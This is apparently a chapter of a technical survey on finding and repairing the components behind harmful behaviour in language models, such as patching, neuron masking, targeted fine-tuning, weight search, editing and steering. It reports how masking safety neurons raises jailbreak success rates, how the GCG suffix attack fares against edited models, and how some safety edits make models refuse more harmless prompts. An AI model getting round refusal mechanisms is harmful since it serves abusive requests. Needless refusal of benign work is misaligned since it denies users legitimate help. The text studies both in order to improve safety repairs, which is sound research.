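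The choice of prompts therefore determines what the test can find. If the chat model's developers compare a prompt that produces an abusive put-down with one that produces a farewell speech, they will mostly find components that distinguish put-downs from speeches. A better comparison is with a put-down request that has nearly the same wording but that the model declines.

Copying can go in either direction between the paired runs. Copying a component's activations from the declined run into the abusive run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore good behaviour. Copying from the abusive run into the declined run tests whether the component's normal activations are *necessary* to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and stress that the two can give different results.

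Suppose the model declines only if one head detects the insult and another detects that the target is a real person, and both fail to do so on the abusive prompt. Restoring either head alone changes nothing, because the other is still wrong, but disrupting either one in the declined run brings the abuse back. If either head were enough to make the model decline, restoring one would stop the abuse and disrupting one would do nothing. Developers who only restore heads, or only disrupt them, can therefore miss both.

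A successful restoration also doesn't locate the origin of a fault. A component in layer 20 of the declined run has received the results of that run's earlier layers, so copying its activations also carries over whatever those layers computed correctly. *Path patching* narrows the search by letting the copied activations reach only one chosen later component.

*Causal tracing* needs only one prompt and three runs. The researcher saves the activations from a normal first run. In the second run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, so that the model no longer answers "Rome". The third run repeats the noisy one with one component's saved activations put back. If "Rome" returns, those activations carry enough information to recover the answer. Like denoising, causal tracing tests sufficiency, but it uses an artificially damaged prompt in place of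 a second real one. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the result is highly sensitive to the amount of noise, and that with slightly less noise than the original method used, the model can still complete the prompt correctly. Tracing an answer to a layer also doesn't establish that this layer is the best one to edit.

### Masking safety neurons, with random controls

Disabling enough neurons will damage any model, so a convincing ablation experiment also disables the same number of randomly chosen neurons as a control. Two studies of refusal included this control.

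Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, studied Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in several languages, including English, Thai, Bengali and Nepali. They identified attention neurons that strongly influence the output on jailbreak prompts but not on ordinary ones, then masked those neurons and counted the harmful requests each model carried out. The table gives the average attack success rates across languages on two sets of harmful prompts.

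| Model and prompts | Unaltered | Random neurons masked | Safety neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 15.6% | 15.4% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 19.9% | 22.5% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 30.2% | 31.5% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 31.5% | 34.3% | 67.5% |

The first row shows a rise of about 26 percentage points from masking safety neurons and almost no change from masking random ones. An attack succeeds only if the reply fulfils the request, so the masked models were evidently still writing usable text. The control is fairly weak, because the researchers selected the safety neurons partly for their influence on the output, and most random neurons have little. A stricter comparison would mask equally influential neurons with no apparent link to safety.

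In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) also measured whether disabling neurons associated with refusing affected other abilities. They set these feed-forward neurons to zero and had GPT-4.1 score the harmfulness of replies to harmful requests. The share of harmful replies rose by 13.3 points on average, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2.2. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 18.2 points with the refusal neurons zeroed and by 7.3 with random neurons zeroed. This suggests that about seven points of the loss come from zeroing neurons of any kind, and that the other 11 arise because the models use some of the same neurons for refusing and for mathematics. A repair that changes those shared neurons could easily make a model worse at mathematics.

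Both experiments found neurons that the models need in order to refuse, but neither located the cause of a failure. By the logic of MUSE, such neurons are *healthy*, since altering them breaks passing cases and repairs no failing ones. Masking them shows what they do, but it doesn't explain why 15.6% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B before anyone masked anything. To explain those successes, Zhang, Xie and colleagues propose that languages with fewer safety neurons are less safe. Their evidence is a correlation across a handful of languages.

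Conversely, a component can be necessary for the abuse without being at fault, like the line that returns the median. The sentence-finishing mechanisms in the jailbreak that Anthropic traced are another example, because ablating them might well stop most other writing as well as the harmful answer.

### When other components compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because later layers may compensate for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. In one example, removing layer 18 caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the answer, which partly offset the removal. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that compensation in that study typically restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the remaining drop is large enough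 to detect in most cases.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found that the rest of a model can compensate when a single attention head is ablated, and they found this in several model families. They compared a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with the fall in that score after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

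They attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to *normalisation*, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. They conclude that compensation is too noisy for a single clear explanation.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some later components are *counterweights*, which always oppose the ablated component in proportion to its signal, and that no component steps in after an ablation. Suppose a head adds 5 to an answer's score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 3, for a net effect of 2. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 2. A researcher who sees the later component go from −3 to 0 could easily mistake this change for compensation triggered by the ablation.

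To test this, the researchers weakened the signal in stages instead of deleting it. A standby component should do nothing until the signal has fallen far enough, whereas a counterweight should change steadily as the signal falls. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 later directions they examined changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the effect. This is good evidence against the standby account, but only for judging whether a statement is true or false, a task where the researchers read the answer from a single token. It is still unclear whether counterweights explain compensation in longer replies, such as abusive messages.

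On either account, a small ablation effect doesn't rule out a suspect. The net effect of 2 is the right figure for developers who plan to remove the head, but it understates the head's contribution. Developers should also ablate suspects in groups, because when two components can each produce the abuse, ablating only one will have little effect.

### States the model never meets

All these interventions can put a network into a state that no real prompt would produce. Ahmad and colleagues measure how far zero ablation can overshoot. A neuron might have an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, which makes its neutral value 5. The false statement is one unit below neutral and zero is five units below, so zeroing the neuron pushes the model towards "false" five times as hard as the false statement would, instead of removing the neuron's signal. For a neuron with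 activations of 1 and −1, zero is the neutral value. Ranking components by the damage their ablation causes is therefore risky, because zeroing can disturb one component much more than another.

Copying real activations reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions, including patching, often move a model's internal states outside their natural range. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but they call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use and that happens to produce the expected answer.

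*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction. For example, suppose one number in a component's output is 1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, but no later layer reads it. Another number strongly affects the answer but is 0 on both prompts. Patching either number from the first prompt into the second leaves the answer unchanged. But if the researcher patches the diagonal direction, which mixes the two equally, the difference in the unread number changes both numbers, and the second prompt's values go from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer changes because the second number is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to tell the prompts apart.

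Researchers disagree about how often this occurs in practice. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the question is hard to settle mainly because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

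## How accurately the responsible components are found

To measure how often a localization method is right, researchers need to know which component is faulty. In the sorting program, it is the line the programmer corrected. Nobody has a similar record of the fault behind a chat model's abusive replies. Ablation can show that a head influences those replies, but an influential part may work correctly, like the line that returns the median.

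One substitute is to treat the components that a second method selects as the correct answer. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), which tests methods for removing memorised personal data from language models, points out that this is circular. A high score would show only that the two methods agree, and both may have picked components that merely respond to the topic of the prompts. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault in a known place or by collecting real faults whose fixes are on record. Software researchers have done both for years, though planted faults have sometimes misled them.

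### Planted and real bugs in ordinary programs

Fault localization often misses the faulty code even in ordinary software, where Liu and colleagues' improved mutation method ranked the fault first in only about a quarter of cases.

*Evaluating and improving fault localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017) tested seven methods on 310 real bugs and 2,995 mutants, which are bugs planted by a tool, from the same open-source Java programs. Each method ranked the program's statements, and its score was the position of the faulty statement divided by the number of statements. A score of 0.02 means that a programmer following the ranking would read 2% of the code before reaching the bug.

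The researchers tested ten claims from earlier papers about which method beats which. Seven held up on the planted bugs, though only three of the differences were large enough to matter. None held up on the real bugs. Four reversed, and the other six differences were not statistically significant. Metallaxis, for example, came first on planted bugs but second to last on real ones, behind simple formulas such as Ochiai and Tarantula. One likely reason is that Metallaxis treats the bug as a mutant, and the planted bugs were mutants.

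Real bugs also often lack a single faulty line. About three quarters of real fixes change several statements, and 30% add new code, so the faulty program contains no wrong line to find. In one bug in Google's Closure compiler, the missing check would have worked equally well in any of three places, and Pearson and colleagues accepted all three as correct answers. An abusive chat model may have a fault of this kind. If its safety training never covered requests for put-downs, the model may lack a mechanism for declining them, and its existing components may not be at fault.

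### Mistakes in training programs

*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four tools that look for mistakes in the program that builds and trains a neural network, not for harmful neurons in the network itself. Such mistakes include a badly chosen learning rate (the size of each training step) and the wrong loss function (the formula for the error that training tries to reduce).

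NeuraLint checks the program against 23 fixed rules without training anything. DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT mainly monitor the training run for warning signs, such as an error that doesn't fall. DeepFD trains the network 20 times and passes statistics from those runs to classifiers trained on other networks to recognize each type of mistake.

The researchers ran the tools on 22 faulty networks. Nine came from StackOverflow questions. The other 13 were working classifiers of digits, photographs or news stories, each with one mistake planted automatically. *Recall* is the share of the real mistakes that a tool finds, and *precision* is the share of its reported mistakes that are real. The table gives the averages, first counting only the known fix as correct and then also counting equivalent fixes.

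| Tool | Recall, known fix only | Precision, known fix only | Recall, equivalent fixes too | Precision, equivalent fixes too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| NeuraLint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

With only the known fix accepted, the best recall was 0.31 and the best precision 0.23, and these came from different tools. Accepting equivalent fixes raised DeepFD's figures to 0.61 and 0.41. (The paper's fault-by-fault results give DeepFD an average precision of 0.37, so 0.41 may be slightly too high.)

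The researchers found the equivalent fixes by changing one setting of the faulty network at a time, training each version ten times, and keeping every version that did at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each planted fault and 28 for each real one. As with the Closure bug, accepting only the known fix would have penalised tools for other suggestions that work.

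The higher figures are generous, however, because the researchers counted each tool's best recall against any accepted fix for a fault, so a long list of fixes gives a tool many chances to match one. DeepFD benefits most from this because it can report only five types of mistake and usually reports three or four at once. On the 13 planted faults, with only the known fix accepted, it identified the right type four times. Choosing the same number of types at random would have been right about five times, so its recall there is no evidence that it does better than chance. It did better than the other tools on the real faults, but those came from the set its developers had used to evaluate it.

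DeepFD also reports the type of fault but not the layer it is in. Excluding the two cases where this matters reduces its recall from 0.31 to 0.21.

There are also doubts about how faithfully benchmarks reproduce real faults. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined 490 faults from five collections and compared the 305 they judged suitable for checking with the original bug reports. The faulty code, the fix and the training data all had to match the report, and the data had to be realistic (not, for example, random numbers). Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) met all the conditions.

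The researchers then dropped the conditions on training data for bugs involving arrays of the wrong shape, which left 90 candidates. They were able to reproduce the failures in 49 of these. So a tool's published accuracy on "real" faults may be partly based on faults that no developer ever had. The 109 networks used to test deepmufl also came from StackOverflow, and similar doubts may apply to them.

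### Personal data planted in known weights

Researchers can check fault localization in a training program against a known fix to its settings. The weights of a trained language model have no such known fix, so Boglioni and colleagues planted information in weights they had chosen in advance.

The researchers used two open models from the OLMo family, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the profiles of 1,200 invented people, including email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the model's weights, excluding the last two layers and a few other parts. Then they continued the model's training on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a group could change only that group's weights, so whatever the model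 learned about a person from that text went into a known set of weights.

The method needed a fairly large share of the weights. With 1% or 2% per group, neither model memorised enough of the data to be useful. With 5%, both did, and their scores on standard exams stayed close to those of the original models.

In the test, the model has to *unlearn* the people in three of the groups, so that it no longer gives out their details, while it retains what it learned about the people in the other three. Boglioni and colleagues tried three existing methods. AlphaEdit rewrites certain feed-forward matrices in a few early and middle layers. MemFlex selects the parts of the network where the gradients for the data to forget and the data to keep point in different directions. SimNPO trains the model against the unwanted answers without choosing a location. The researchers also built an *oracle*, which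 is given the correct weights in advance and changes only those, using simple training that makes the unwanted answers less likely and the wanted ones more likely.

The researchers measured localization precision with ROC AUC. They scored every weight by how strongly the unlearning had changed it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and a method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5. The researchers scored the changes in several ways, such as by their size or by whether they reversed what the planting had done, and reported each method's best result.

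The table gives the results of the main experiment, in which the smaller model had to forget some people's email addresses and keep a different kind of detail about others. (In early trials, some methods unlearned poorly when the details to forget and the details to keep were of the same kind.) The last two columns show the share of tokens in the correct answers that the model still reproduced.

| Method | ROC AUC | Reproduced from email addresses to forget | Reproduced from other details to keep |
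|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

All three existing methods were at or near chance, and none exceeded 0.516 on either model with any of the four kinds of data. SimNPO shows how little the outputs reveal about location. It removed most of the email addresses and kept all the details it was meant to keep, while changing the correct weights barely more than the rest. (The oracle probably fell short of 1 because it left some of the correct weights unchanged, and these tie with the weights outside the set.)

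The oracle also did less damage. On the larger model, removing email addresses with SimNPO lowered its MMLU exam score by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 points for the oracle.

Next, to test whether the data had really gone, the researchers fine-tuned the treated models on other people's details and then tried repeatedly to extract the 100 profiles the models should have forgotten. For email addresses, the models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many profiles, those treated with SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. For phone and licence numbers, however, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle, so a method can sometimes withstand this attack without changing the right weights.

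Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make erasure more robust. The evidence is suggestive, but the oracle differs from the other methods in its training procedure as well as in the weights it targets. A cleaner comparison would apply the oracle's procedure to all the weights, or to a random set of the same size. The design also makes erasure easier for the oracle, because the data to forget and the data to keep are stored in separate weights. Developers repairing an abusive model can't assume this separation. Yan and colleagues, for example, found that some of the neurons a model uses for refusing also matter for mathematics.

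A more basic problem is that each group's weights are scattered individually at random across the network, so every neuron and attention head contains roughly the same share of them. A neuron with 4,000 incoming weights would have about 200 from each group. No ranking of neurons could pick out the responsible ones, because all are about equally responsible. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole matrices or modules, so their scores of about 0.5 were almost inevitable. Precision was no better when the researchers measured it only within the parts each of these methods could edit, but the correct weights are scattered at random there too.

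Ordinary training puts no such restriction on where a model stores information. The model may concentrate a fact or a habit in certain neurons, in which case *LACUNA* makes localization look harder than it is. Or it may spread the information over far more than 5% of the weights, leaving no compact set to find. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that storage in ordinary models may not be very localized. They also tried assigning whole heads and neurons to each group, and the models memorised the data about equally well. But they chose scattered weights because this requires no assumptions about the model's architecture.

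A version with whole neurons would be a much better test of the suspiciousness scores and activation contrasts that developers might use on a chat model. Developers could also plant abusive behaviour in chosen neurons of a spare copy of the model and check whether their method finds it. Failure would be a good reason to distrust the method, but success would be weaker evidence that it works, because Pearson and colleagues found that performance on planted faults poorly predicted performance on real ones.

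### Repeatable and correct selections

When researchers don't know the right answer, it is still useful to check whether a method gives the same answer twice, but a method can be consistently wrong. The tools that Humbatova and colleagues tested gave the same output on each of 20 runs. Yet for 20 of the 22 networks, one of these tools, UMLAUT, recommended changing the last layer's activation function to softmax, and in 73% of those cases the layer was already using it.

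In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that their method selects neurons fairly consistently in language models. The method trains a linear probe in each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using feed-forward neuron activations. It selects the neurons with unusually large positive probe weights and trains only those to improve refusals. On ten text models, this reduced the average jailbreak success rate from 44.5% to 1.1%, while the average MMLU score fell from 60.9% to 57.2%.

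To check the selection, the researchers repeated it with different random seeds for training the probe and then with a different set of harmful prompts. They measured the overlap as the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Across seeds, the average overlap was 76.8%, ranging from 63.3% to 90.5% depending on the model. Across the two sets of harmful prompts, it was 90.2%. For two selections of 100 neurons each, an overlap of 76.8% means they share about 87.

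Changing only the seed altered the selection of neurons more than changing the harmful prompts did. Since the model and prompts were the same across seeds, some of the disagreement must come from training the probe. Developers could reduce it by training several probes and keeping the neurons that most of them select.

These figures are weak evidence that the method found the right neurons. In both prompt sets, the harmless examples came from the same collection of reasoning questions. A neuron that responds to crime, or just to the style of a dangerous request, would help the probe every time, so the method would always select it. The success of the later training doesn't show that the neurons are the right ones either, because Behrouzi and colleagues did not train an equal number of random neurons for comparison.

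Li, Su and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They examined four methods for finding "safety regions", the parts of a model that make it more or less safe when changed. The methods select individual weights, neurons, weights in LoRA's added matrices, and a run of whole layers, respectively. They applied each method to ten sets of harmful prompts and divided the number of components selected every time by the number selected at least once.

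This overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72. It was lowest, at 0.01, for the LoRA method on a Mistral model. The researchers couldn't report an overlap for the method that selects layers because they couldn't reproduce the step that sets the exact range.

Removing components that also matter for harmless prompts reduced the overlap much further, from 0.62 to 0.16 for the neuron method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Much of the original agreement evidently came from components the model uses for both harmful and harmless prompts. Developers making a targeted repair would want to avoid changing those components, and the methods agreed poorly on the rest.

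Li and colleagues' figures look much worse than those for *NeST*, partly because they compare ten selections instead of two. If 100 neurons are truly responsible and each run misses a random five, any two runs will have an overlap of about 0.90, but only about 60 neurons will appear in all ten runs, for a ten-way overlap of about 0.60. Selections with an overlap of 0.62 across ten sets may therefore be nearly as stable as those with 0.90 across two, although 0.16 still indicates serious disagreement.

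The choice of prompt sets also matters. Nine of Li and colleagues' ten sets came from a single source. In a test of the neuron method on Llama 3, adding the last of these nine lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, so the selection seemed stable. When the one set from another source was added last, the overlap fell by 23.7%. The developers of the abusive chat model would therefore learn little from finding that both halves of their 20 failing prompts give the same neurons. They should also collect put-down requests written by other people, or in other languages, and rank the neurons again.

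The amount of overlap between selections doesn't prove whether a selection is right or wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that other neurons may take over when a developer freezes the selected ones. If a model has several mechanisms that can each produce a refusal, two methods could select different neurons and both be correct, just as the missing check in Closure could be added in any of three valid places. But if each set of prompts produces a different list, developers still have no good reason to edit the neurons on one list instead of another.

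### Locations after further training

A correct location may not stay correct during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on various tasks and tracked each task's *circuit*, the components and connections that contribute most to the task, throughout training. Their components are whole weight matrices, such as the one that computes an attention head's queries. They scored each connection by activation patching.

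They then measured how far the circuit had shifted by adding up the changes in all the connections' scores. The circuits shifted substantially during fine-tuning, even on a task where the model's accuracy was already above 85% before training. Attention components shifted more than feed-forward ones. When the researchers trained a model to unlearn biology facts, for example, the shift was 0.84 for attention components and 0.57 for feed-forward ones.

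Some of this movement may be measurement noise. Chen and colleagues also searched for each circuit using different random samples of the same task's data, without changing the model. In the biology experiment, the two rankings of connections had a correlation of 0.96 for feed-forward components but only 0.78 for attention. Attention scores vary more even when the model is unchanged, which could explain part of the difference between the two kinds of component.

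The researchers also tested whether the initial circuit was a useful guide for training. On an arithmetic task, training only the 800 components in the circuit worked better than training the whole model, but about as well as training 800 random components, so the benefit seems to have come from changing fewer weights. For the biology facts, which depend more on feed-forward components, the initial circuit had a small advantage over a random choice. After training, the model got 73.6% of the biology questions wrong with the initial circuit and 71.6% with the random choice, and it kept slightly more of its other ability with the initial circuit.

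Refusal seems to depend on both attention heads and feed-forward neurons, so we can't infer from the arithmetic and biology results how quickly a ranking made for a safety repair would go out of date. The cautious course is to rank the components again after every round of training.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the result, then went back to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. On arithmetic, this clearly beat using the initial circuit. But it requires a full round of training before the targeted one can begin, so it is mainly evidence that a method for predicting where a circuit will move would be useful.

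## Changing the model at the chosen place

In the sorting program, the correction was obvious once Zeller had found the wrong argument. But the developers of the abusive chat model can't tell from a suspicious neuron's score whether to raise its weights, lower them or replace them. A repair method has to find the new values and keep the change from spoiling replies that were already fine.

### Training one layer at a time

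Training is the usual way to find new weights, and a targeted repair can freeze everything outside the chosen part while it trains. *IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) chooses the part again at every training step. It calculates how sharply the model's probability of writing a few toxic texts would change if each weight changed slightly. It combines these gradients into one number per layer (the square root of the sum of their squares) and picks the layer with the largest number. It then trains only that layer, on harmless continuations of the toxic texts' prompts.

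The training tries to reduce this total:

0.5 × error on the harmless continuations + KL divergence from the original model on ordinary text

The second term limits side effects using *KL divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For each possible next token, it multiplies the new probability by the natural logarithm of new ÷ old, then adds up the results. Suppose the original model gave two tokens a 50% chance each. If the repaired model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02, and if it gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.37. The term therefore penalizes large shifts much more than small ones. The ordinary text was about 15,000 passages that each model had written itself, minus the toxic ones.

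The researchers repaired two versions of GPT-2 and one of GPT-Neo, with 0.8 to 1.6 billion parameters. These old models only continue text and were not trained as chatbots. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, IRepair cut the average toxicity score by 88.7%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains all the weights to make a good continuation more likely than a bad one, cut it by 61.8%. IRepair's reduction was 43.6% larger than DPO's, the figure the paper leads with.

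IRepair also did 46% less damage than DPO, as measured by *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to real text. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by 11% with IRepair and 20.3% with DPO. The researchers measured side effects only by perplexity, on this text and one other collection, so they could have missed problems such as a chat model refusing to write a farewell speech.

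It is hard to tell how much of IRepair's advantage comes from choosing the right layer. IRepair beat DPO on both measures even without the KL term, so that term isn't the main reason. But the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and the rate for IRepair with the KL term was 50 times as high as DPO's. They argue that a method that changes only a small part of the model can safely take larger steps, which is plausible. They also trained each model only once with each method.

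Gu and colleagues objected to comparing gradients between layers, and the same objection can be made to how IRepair chooses a layer. A large gradient shows only that changing the layer would have a large effect, but Imtiaz and colleagues call a layer's gradient its level of toxicity.

They did test whether it helps to keep choosing layers during training. One variant trained only a single layer, picked at the start using 2,000 toxic examples. On the larger GPT-2, where the top layer scored 28% above the next, this worked as well as the full method. On the other two models, where the leading layers had similar scores, toxicity stayed at about 40 out of 100, almost where it began. Toxicity in those models may involve several layers, or the most responsive layer may change during training, as the circuits did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The fixed variant also trains fewer weights, which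 could partly explain why it failed there.

### Tuning and strengthening safety components

A developer can freeze far more of the model than IRepair does and train only selected neurons. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned only the neurons they identified as important for safety. The harm score fell from 65.5 to 2.0 on Llama 3 8B, from 70.8 to 4.5 on Mistral 7B and from 93.5 to 3.0 on Vicuna 13B. Behrouzi and colleagues' *NeST* is a similar repair. A second version of Zhao and colleagues' method is meant to withstand later fine-tuning. It separates the safety neurons from the "foundation" neurons that the model needs for everything else, so that training on a new task is less likely to disturb the safety neurons.

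This kind of training is quick. *NeuroBreak* (2025), a tool for inspecting jailbreaks, tunes safety neurons on prompts that got past the model, each paired with a refusal. The tuning took 40 to 55 seconds on a model with 8 billion parameters and about a minute on one with 70 billion, not counting the search for the neurons. Each refusal combines a stock opening, such as "I cannot provide guidance on", with the name of the harmful category. But a model tuned only on refusals has no examples of where refusing should stop, so the developers of the chat model would do better to mix in benign neighbours with helpful answers.

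Chu and colleagues change the model without training it. Besides the detection heads and refusal heads described earlier, they look for *safety neurons*, which are feed-forward neurons whose output points strongly in the refusing direction. They double the output weights of the top 3% of detection heads and the top 3% of refusal heads. For some models, they also multiply the output weights of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. A head that used to add a vector of length 0.4 to the residual stream now adds one of length 0.8 in the same direction. The architecture stays the same, and the model runs as fast as before.

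They tested this on six models against GCG, an attack that adds a string of optimised nonsense to a harmful prompt. Even when the attack computed new strings against the edited models, the average share of safe replies rose from 43% to about 70%. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by an average of 1.7 points. Five of the six edited models also refused more harmless prompts that look harmful, with refusal rates rising by 6.5 to 16.7 points. The largest increase took Mistral from refusing 32% of these prompts to refusing 48%, though the paper describes the increases as modest.

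Too large a multiplier can undo the benefit. Llama 3 gave safe replies to 99% of the attacks when both kinds of head were doubled, but to only 8% when both were multiplied by 4.

Scaling strengthens parts that already work, so it can help only if the model already has some tendency to decline. If the chat model's detection heads react weakly to put-down requests, doubling their output may be enough. If they don't react at all, doubling their output changes nothing, and the developers will have to train or steer the model.

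### Searching for better weights

Training needs a gradient, which requires a target that changes smoothly with the weights. A grader's pass-or-fail verdict doesn't change smoothly, but a trial-and-error search can still use it because the search only has to compare the results of different weight settings.

Arachne, the best-known tool of this type, first looks for weights that score highly on both their influence on the output and the gradient of the error. It then tries new values for them using *differential evolution*. This search keeps a population of candidate settings, makes new ones by adding the difference between two settings to a third, and keeps those that do better.

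*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to transformers. It multiplies both of Arachne's measures by a score for the neuron that the weight belongs to. This score is high if the neuron is strongly active on failing inputs and its activity varies differently on failing and passing inputs. The search gives each candidate repair credit for every image the repaired model classifies correctly, and partial credit for a wrong answer that comes close. It averages this credit separately over the passing and failing images, then adds the two averages, counting the failing one ten times as much. The passing images are included to limit side effects.

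The researchers tested RepTran on an image classifier with 12 layers, changing 472 weights in the last feed-forward block, or 0.01% of that block's weights. They defined 18 faults, such as mistaking one particular class for another. Each repair used between 14 and 56 misclassified images, and they tested it on different images that the model had misclassified in the same way. The table gives the averages.

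| Weights changed | Target mistakes repaired | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| 472 chosen by RepTran | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| About 11 chosen by Arachne | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| 472 chosen at random | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.5% | 0.0% |

RepTran clearly beats random selection of the same number of weights, so its ranking finds weights that are useful for the repair. The comparison with Arachne is less fair because Arachne changed so few weights. When Ishimoto and colleagues modified Arachne to select 472 weights, the same number as RepTran, the two tools' results were nearly identical. Yet they typically selected different weights, with a median overlap of 0.13 across the settings tested. Evidently, many different small sets of weights can support the same repair.

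RepTran's repair rate and break rate are percentages of very different numbers of images. For the most common confusion between two classes in one dataset, RepTran repaired 20 of 21 test images. It also broke 0.9% of the about 9,100 images that the classifier had previously got right, or roughly 80 images. That could still be a good trade if the target mistake is dangerous and the new ones are harmless.

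Nobody has shown that RepTran works on language models, and Ishimoto and colleagues leave open whether the search would finish in a practical amount of time. An image classifier gives its answer in a single run, but to test one candidate on the chat model's 100 prompts, the developers would have to generate and grade 100 whole replies. A search with 50 candidates over 50 generations would require 250,000 replies. The developers could reduce that number by screening candidates on a few prompts first.

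*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a search that learns which weights should change together. It chooses the neurons with an approximation to the *Shapley value*, which is a component's average effect on the output over every order in which the components could be added. On a score that combines successful repair with preserved accuracy, the method beat the best alternatives by up to 10.56% at removing *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers planted in the training data to cause a chosen mistake. But the localization step for backdoors compares the faulty network with a clean version, and developers who have one may not need a repair.

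### Edits that leave chosen inputs alone

The KL term and the search score both discourage side effects but do not rule them out. AlphaEdit, one of the methods Boglioni and colleagues tested, instead restricts the edit so that it has almost no effect on a chosen set of inputs.

Suppose a tiny part of a model takes two numbers, multiplies them by weights of 2 and 1, and adds the results. A prompt that the developers want to protect produces the input (1, 0), so the output is 2. A failing prompt produces (1, 1), so the output is 3, and the developers want it to be 0. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this subtracts 1.5 from each, giving 0.5 and −0.5. The failing prompt's output is now 0, but the protected prompt's output has fallen from 2 to 0.5.

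AlphaEdit would apply a *projection*, which removes the part of any proposed change that acts on protected inputs. Here the protected input uses only the first number, so the projection turns a change of (a, b) into (0, b). The method then looks for the best edit of this form, which is to subtract 3 from the second weight. The weights become 2 and −2, so the failing prompt's output is 0 and the protected prompt's output is still 2.

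The feed-forward matrices that AlphaEdit changes have thousands of inputs instead of two. The method collects these inputs from a large sample of general text and finds the directions in which they have almost no component. It allows only edits that act along those directions. The inputs can still have small components there, so the protection is approximate even for the sample.

The constraint doesn't protect inputs outside the sample. The edit changes the output for a benign neighbour with the input (1, 0.8) from 2.8 to 0.4. The developers could add the neighbour to the protected set, but in two dimensions that would leave no direction to edit in. A real matrix has many more directions to edit in, though each new kind of protected input removes some of them. In *LACUNA*, AlphaEdit also damaged many of the details it was meant to keep, despite the constraint.

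AlphaEdit is also designed for changing facts, where the developer can specify the new answer. Ishimoto and colleagues point out that two older fact editors, ROME and MEND, each take one prompt and its new output, whereas a repair starts from a set of failures and has to generalise to others of the same type. For the chat model, the developers would have to turn "decline this request" into a particular output for the edited matrix, and then check that the edit also works for requests about other colleagues.

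### Steering the model as it runs

*Activation steering* leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the residual stream during each run. For safety repairs, this is usually the direction associated with refusing:

new state = old state + strength × refusal direction

Four methods differ mainly in when they add the vector and how they set its strength. Plain activation steering (AST) adds the same vector for every prompt, so it pushes the model to refuse a request for a farewell speech as strongly as a request for an insult. Only the choice of strength limits the side effects.

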